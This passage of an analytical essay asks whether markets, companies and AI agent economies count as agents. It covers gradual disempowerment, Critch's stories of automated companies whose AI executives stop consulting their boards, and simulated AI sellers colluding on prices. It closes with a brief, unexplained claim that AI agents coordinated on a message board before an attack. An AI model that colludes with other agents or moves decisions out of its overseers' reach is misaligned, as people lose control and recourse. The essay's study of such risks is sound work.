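A baby's guardian can look for signs of hunger or pain, but the river's representatives have no such signs to go on, unless large systems can be conscious in ways that people fail to notice. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel takes this possibility seriously in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015), where materialism is the view that minds are entirely physical.

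Schwitzgebel assumes that a rabbit is conscious because of how its parts are organised. If so, a creature made of different parts could be conscious too. He imagines an alien whose brain is spread among detachable limbs that signal to one another with light, and another whose head contains millions of ants that do the work of neurons. He argues that materialists should accept that such aliens could be conscious, since only prejudice about size and shape counts against them. But the United States also has parts that exchange huge amounts of information, and it monitors itself, for example through its census, and responds to threats. A materialist would therefore struggle to explain why the aliens could be conscious but the country could not.

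One answer is that a conscious being cannot have other conscious beings as parts. Schwitzgebel finds this rule arbitrary. If tiny conscious creatures took over the work of your neurons and you went on behaving as before, it would be strange for that to end your consciousness.

In *What Is It Like to Be a Group Agent?* (2018), List argues tentatively that group agents are not conscious. He uses integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness depends on how much information a system carries as a whole beyond what its parts carry separately. People in a company exchange a few messages and otherwise work apart, so they are much less integrated than the neurons in a brain. The theory also holds that when systems overlap, only the most integrated one is conscious, which would be the individual brain and not the company. The same reasoning counts against markets being conscious, since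 traders often exchange little more than bids and offers. However, many scientists reject integrated information theory, and List's conclusion depends on it.

If companies are agents without consciousness, they are a useful test of whether agency alone gives a being interests. List thinks their lack of consciousness limits their moral claims, and that their rights should serve the people they affect. A company's bankruptcy may be terrible for its staff and customers, but few people think it is also a loss to the company itself that would matter even if everyone else were better off.

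Some recent work on AI, by contrast, suggests that agency might be enough to give a system interests. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue that there is a realistic chance that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have robust agency, and that either might make them moral patients. By robust agency they mean more than following a goal, such as the ability to plan and perhaps to reflect on one's own beliefs and desires. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* that some AI agents may have wellbeing even if they are not conscious. On one common theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. If an AI agent really wants something, the theory seems to imply that failing to get it is bad for the agent.

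Having goals is a very weak requirement for having interests. The can-collecting robot has a goal in List and Pettit's sense, but it is hard to believe that someone harms the robot by moving a can. A requirement of robust agency excludes the robot, but it may well include a company, which can make long-term plans and revise its own aims. If it does, someone who thinks that agency is enough must accept that companies have interests that count for their own sake, or explain what companies lack. The obvious answer is consciousness, but that concedes that agency is not enough.

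Long and Sebo's case for caution can survive this objection, since they need only a realistic chance that agency matters by itself. But their argument gives much less support to concern for a market or a forest. According to Andrews, the philosopher Val Plumwood counted goal-directedness among several mindlike qualities, and thought that respect for nature should acknowledge such differences in kind instead of ranking them on a single scale. Even on this generous view, someone would first have to show that the forest has a goal.

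## What changes in reasoning about AI if the economy is, or is not, an agent?

Suppose AI agents working for shops and haulage firms come to arrange most of a country's road freight, and the government wants fewer lorries at night. Officials might call the freight market an agent in order to predict how it will resist new rules, choose where to intervene, bargain with it or deter it, or hold it responsible. Each of these uses requires the market to have different properties.

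### Four uses of the word

We can predict resistance to a policy without assuming that the economy is an agent. If the government bans heavy lorries at night, the AI agents that arrange deliveries will probably book more small vans, because each still has deliveries to make. Officials can foresee this, as they can the effects of price caps, by thinking about what the participants want. Treating the market as an agent would lead to additional predictions, such as that hauliers in one region would accept losses to weaken the ban nationally, even if none of them gained by it.

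AI agents could make a market very good at getting around a ban. Miehling and colleagues rank systems by how they adapt. A language model adjusts to what is in its conversation, some robotic grippers update their settings after a failed grasp, and people can switch to a different kind of strategy. They think a group can adapt better than its members. But the agency they describe is freedom to choose the means, while a human user supplies the goal. A freight market has thousands of users with different tasks, so their AI agents could find many ways around a ban without the market having a goal of its own.

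To choose where to intervene, officials need to know what keeps the night traffic going. If one badly designed dispatch program sends out most of the lorries, they can get its owner to fix it. If firms drive at night because the roads are empty, other programs will soon replace the lost traffic, so a night toll would work better. For this purpose, the traffic pattern has to be robust, but the system producing it doesn't have to be an agent.

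Bargaining and deterrence need much more, because the other side has to understand an offer or a threat and be able to act on it as a single agent. Suppose the government threatens to close the market unless night traffic stops. Each of 1,000 firms saves £20 a night by driving at night, and closure would cost each of them £1,000 a night. A single agent in charge of all the lorries would give in, losing £20,000 to avoid losing £1 million. But if one firm's restraint lowers the chance of closure by a tenth of a percentage point, the firm would give up £20 for a benefit worth £1, so it keeps driving. A fine on each journey works even if the firms can't act together. AI agents might be able to negotiate a binding deal to share out the cuts, but that would create an organisation the government could bargain with.

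Responsibility needs a system that can respond to moral criticism, and nobody in the freight market can answer for the total number of lorries. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose treating some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. Their claim is about what these systems do, and it does not make the systems persons. They worry that firms can hand important decisions to AI while the law leaves it unclear who is responsible. The label may help lawmakers notice where power lies, but it doesn't give a program money to pay damages. A haulier could also use the label to blame its software, which seems a good reason to keep the haulier liable.

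### Losing control without anyone taking it

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system tries to seize power. They call each of these three systems aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. People keep the systems aligned partly on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting, and partly without trying, because the systems depend on them. For example, firms pay workers, who then spend their wages on things they want. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP and pay is about 60%.

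If AI can do most work more cheaply, firms that keep human workers will lose business to firms that don't, and less money will reach households. States may also come to need citizens less, though they now rely on them to pay taxes and to serve as officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them, and the same might be true of governments that live on taxes from AI companies. Ideologies that ruin their followers have usually declined with them, but AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology even when few human followers remain.

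People could lose influence while getting richer. Suppose people do 90% of an economy's spending and AI-run companies do 10%, buying computers and power stations for their own growth. People's spending grows by 2% a year and the companies' by 20%. The companies overtake people in the fourteenth year. After 30 years people spend 81% more than at the start, but their share of the total has fallen to about 6%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute when people can no longer get what they need. If land went to buyers in proportion to their spending, people would have about a fourteenth of the land they had before.

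The argument made by Kulveit and colleagues doesn't require the economy to be an agent. They say that individuals and institutions following their local incentives would be enough, without deliberate action by AI systems. They also imagine states that pursue their own persistence and power. A state might well be an agent with such an aim, but the argument still works if its officials are only trying to cut costs or keep up with other countries.

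The lack of a single culprit makes remedies harder to find. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) relies largely on downstream measures, which manage how society adopts AI and ensure that people's needs are met. A government could, for instance, tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

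The philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that people would not let this happen so quietly. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he argues that such scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but omit feedback that would slow it down. People act on what they expect, as depositors do when they empty a sound bank because they think it will fail. Fear of AI could similarly lead to mass movements and serious conflict before AI replaces most workers. He calls such a break a social singularity.

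This criticism is fair to make of any forecast of smooth decline, but it applies less well to Kulveit and colleagues. They discuss regulation, taxes and cultural resistance, but expect countries that give up the benefits of AI to fall behind those that don't. The disagreement is partly about timing. A drivers' strike can stop deliveries only while firms need drivers, so resistance would probably work best early, when the danger is hardest to see. Unions and parliaments can organise that resistance because they, unlike the economy, can decide to act.

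### Processes that continue whoever carries them out

The AI researcher Andrew Critch had made a related argument in 2021 that focused more on what keeps such a process going. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up. Different people may lead at different times. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than that friend's.

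Critch tells several versions of a story about automated companies. Software replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another. In a third, banks automate themselves to keep up, and countries with strict rules relax them or lose business to countries with looser ones. In every version, the companies come to trade mostly with one another, until they use up resources that people need to survive. The order of events makes little difference, because competition favours whoever produces faster at each step.

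We can explain such an outcome by saying that many agents each contributed to the disaster, or that competitive pressure gradually excluded people. Critch thinks both explanations are correct, just as chemistry and biology can both describe a human body. The first suggests building AI systems that care whether people survive, and the second suggests reducing the pressure. He wants both, and adds that some of these processes are useful, such as the routines that keep very reliable organisations safe.

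He decides not to call the processes agents, because he thinks it would cause more confusion than it is worth. For readers who want to call them agents anyway, he suggests informally defining such an agent as a process whose boundary cuts across those of the agents it runs on, and which tends to keep working if someone interferes with one of them. Rush-hour traffic would probably meet this definition, yet one can predict it from where the drivers are going and which roads are open. That seems a good reason to follow his advice and not call these processes agents.

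Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the idea, writes in a comment (as tkgilbert) that it applies where roles explain more than particular agents do. To understand a market failure, for example, one would ask whether there are monopolies, unions or captured regulators instead of studying what each firm might do. He thinks the remedy may include new grounds for using antitrust law against AI companies.

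Other researchers objected that the stories work only if the AI systems fail to serve their owners. A company run by a faithful AI would compete just as hard, but it would still spend its profits as its shareholders wished, and would buy them food if food ran short. Supporting people need not slow the company's growth much. In the earlier example, a company that gave up one percentage point of annual growth to support people would grow by 19% a year instead of 20%. After 30 years it would still be 78% as large as a rival that gave up nothing.

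Critch replied that delay may be the larger disadvantage. He imagines that each company's board at first meets often with its automated chief executive, to check that the board agrees with the AI's decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so each board tells its AI to stop consulting the board. Every board would prefer that all companies kept the meetings, but the boards fail to agree to keep them. Each AI has done what its board asked, but the company still serves people less well. One possible reply is that faithful AI systems could also help the boards reach an agreement. The two sides therefore differ mainly over whether companies could agree before those that ignore human wishes gain a decisive lead.

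### Who wants the AI race?

Critch includes a race to the bottom on AI safety among these processes, because a company that keeps its standards falls behind competitors that lower theirs. He also cites research that found some industries have raced towards higher standards instead.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. But competition continued, and Anthropic launched another model ten days after the essay appeared.

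The race could arise from two companies with ordinary aims, even if it seems to have an aim of its own that the people running the leading companies cannot overrule. Suppose the first company has the following payoffs, and the second company has the same payoffs with the roles reversed.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 1 |

Each company gets one more point by racing than by slowing down, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by slowing down together. Their chief executives can sincerely call for a slower pace while their companies speed up. If a government fined each racer 2 points, a company that raced would get 2 if its rival slowed down and −1 if its rival raced. Slowing down would be better in both cases, since it would get the company 3 or 0.

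A fine may not be necessary. If racing alone had a payoff of only 2, perhaps because an accident would hurt everyone, each company would choose to slow down as long as it was confident the other would too. Outside evaluators could help provide that confidence. We can't tell from the public statements which case is closer to the truth. An executive might also call for a slower pace because it would hold his rivals back more than his own company.

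If the race were an agent, it might respond to a settlement between the two companies by pursuing its aim through others, and governments would have to find out how it made decisions. But a third company might also speed up after such a settlement just to make money. A collective action problem calls for an agreement that covers all the serious competitors and lets them check on one another. Companies and states can sign one because they are organised institutions. Competition law could obstruct such an agreement, since the rules Gilbert would use against monopolies often forbid rivals to agree to produce less.

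### Two ways to be wrong

There is some evidence that talking about a market as an agent distorts forecasts. In *Metaphors and the market*, Morris, Sheldon and colleagues (2006) showed Cornell students how the Nasdaq share index had moved on six days, three rising and three falling. Some students read commentary with agent metaphors, such as "climbed", while others read object metaphors, such as "was pushed", or plain descriptions. The students saw prices in either a graph or a table, and rated where the index would close the next day from 1 (much lower) to 7 (much higher). Day-to-day share movements are close to random, so the students had no good reason to expect a trend to continue.

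The next table gives the students' average rating after rising days minus their average after falling days. A larger gap means they more strongly expected trends to continue.

| Commentary | Gap with graphs | Gap with tables |
|---|---|---|
| Agent metaphors | 1.51 | 1.05 |
| Object metaphors | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| No metaphors | 0.42 | 0.93 |

Morris and colleagues think a graph makes the price look like something moving under its own power. On their view, if students had merely taken "climbed" as a sign that the commentator was confident, the wording should have mattered as much with tables. But for the students' own forecasts, the difference between graphs and tables was not statistically significant. The wording also seemed to work largely by changing what students thought the commentator expected, so the simpler explanation remains possible. (The paper gives the number of students as 64,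 although its statistics imply 108.)

Morris and colleagues found that commentators on a CNBC television programme used agent metaphors in a larger share of their descriptions of share indices on days when prices rose more. Of 1,454 descriptions from the first half of 2000, 569 used such metaphors, and the pattern appeared again in 774 descriptions from the following winter. In a last experiment, 70 Stanford students described charts aloud and also used more agent language for rises, even when a rise meant that energy shortages were getting worse.

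Nobody traded in these studies, so they don't measure what the mistake costs. Morris and colleagues cite other research in which the investors who traded most earned the lowest returns, which suggests that misplaced confidence about short-term trends can be expensive.

Failing to recognise an agent can also be expensive. Suppose the largest hauliers' AI agents begin to coordinate, keeping lorries idle to raise prices and punishing any firm that undercuts the rest. Officials who see only a market may decide that lorries are scarce and subsidise new ones, which the group can also keep idle. If they suspect a cartel, they will instead look for the messages the AI agents use to coordinate.

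How sure should they be before they act? Let p be the probability that there is such a group, M the cost of missing it and F the cost of a false alarm. A precaution that would prevent the harm is worth taking if pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means

p > F / (F + M).

If missing the group would cost £20 million and an unnecessary inspection of messages £1 million, an inspection is worthwhile once the probability that the group is an agent is above about 5%. Closing the market for a month might cost £20 million in lost trade, so officials would need to be at least 50% sure. They could therefore start inspecting the agents' messages before settling whether the group is an agent.

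### Rules for markets of AI agents

Kulveit and colleagues call for research into "ecosystem alignment", by which they mean keeping human values and agency in large systems of people and machines. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider one such system, a market of AI agents. They ask whether people will design these markets deliberately or let them grow, and how easily money and problems will spread from them to the rest of the economy. They also propose rules, such as giving each user's agent the same budget in an auction for scarce resources, so that people with better agents or more money don't get everything.

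*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), also by Tomašev and colleagues, addresses the possibility that very general abilities will appear first in groups of AI agents with different skills. Testing the agents one at a time could then miss what they can do together. The paper's proposed safeguards include verified identities, reputations, transaction records and circuit breakers that halt trading when something goes wrong. In the freight market, a haulier's AI agent might have to post a deposit and lose it if inspectors found the agent fixing prices.

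Most of these rules would be useful whether or not the market was an agent. A deposit changes what each participant gains by cheating, and a record of messages helps officials find out whether some participants have formed a group.

*Institutional AI* (2026) describes a test of a similar idea in simulated markets, where AI sellers could raise prices by jointly producing less. Telling the sellers in writing not to collude made no reliable difference. Public rules with automatic penalties cut the share of runs with severe collusion from 50% to about 6%. This fits Critch's view that changing the structure can work where instructions to each agent fail. But this was an easy case, because the experimenters could see every sale and decide what counted as collusion. A real exchange would also have to deal with agents that coordinated elsewhere, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board before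 the Hugging Face attack.
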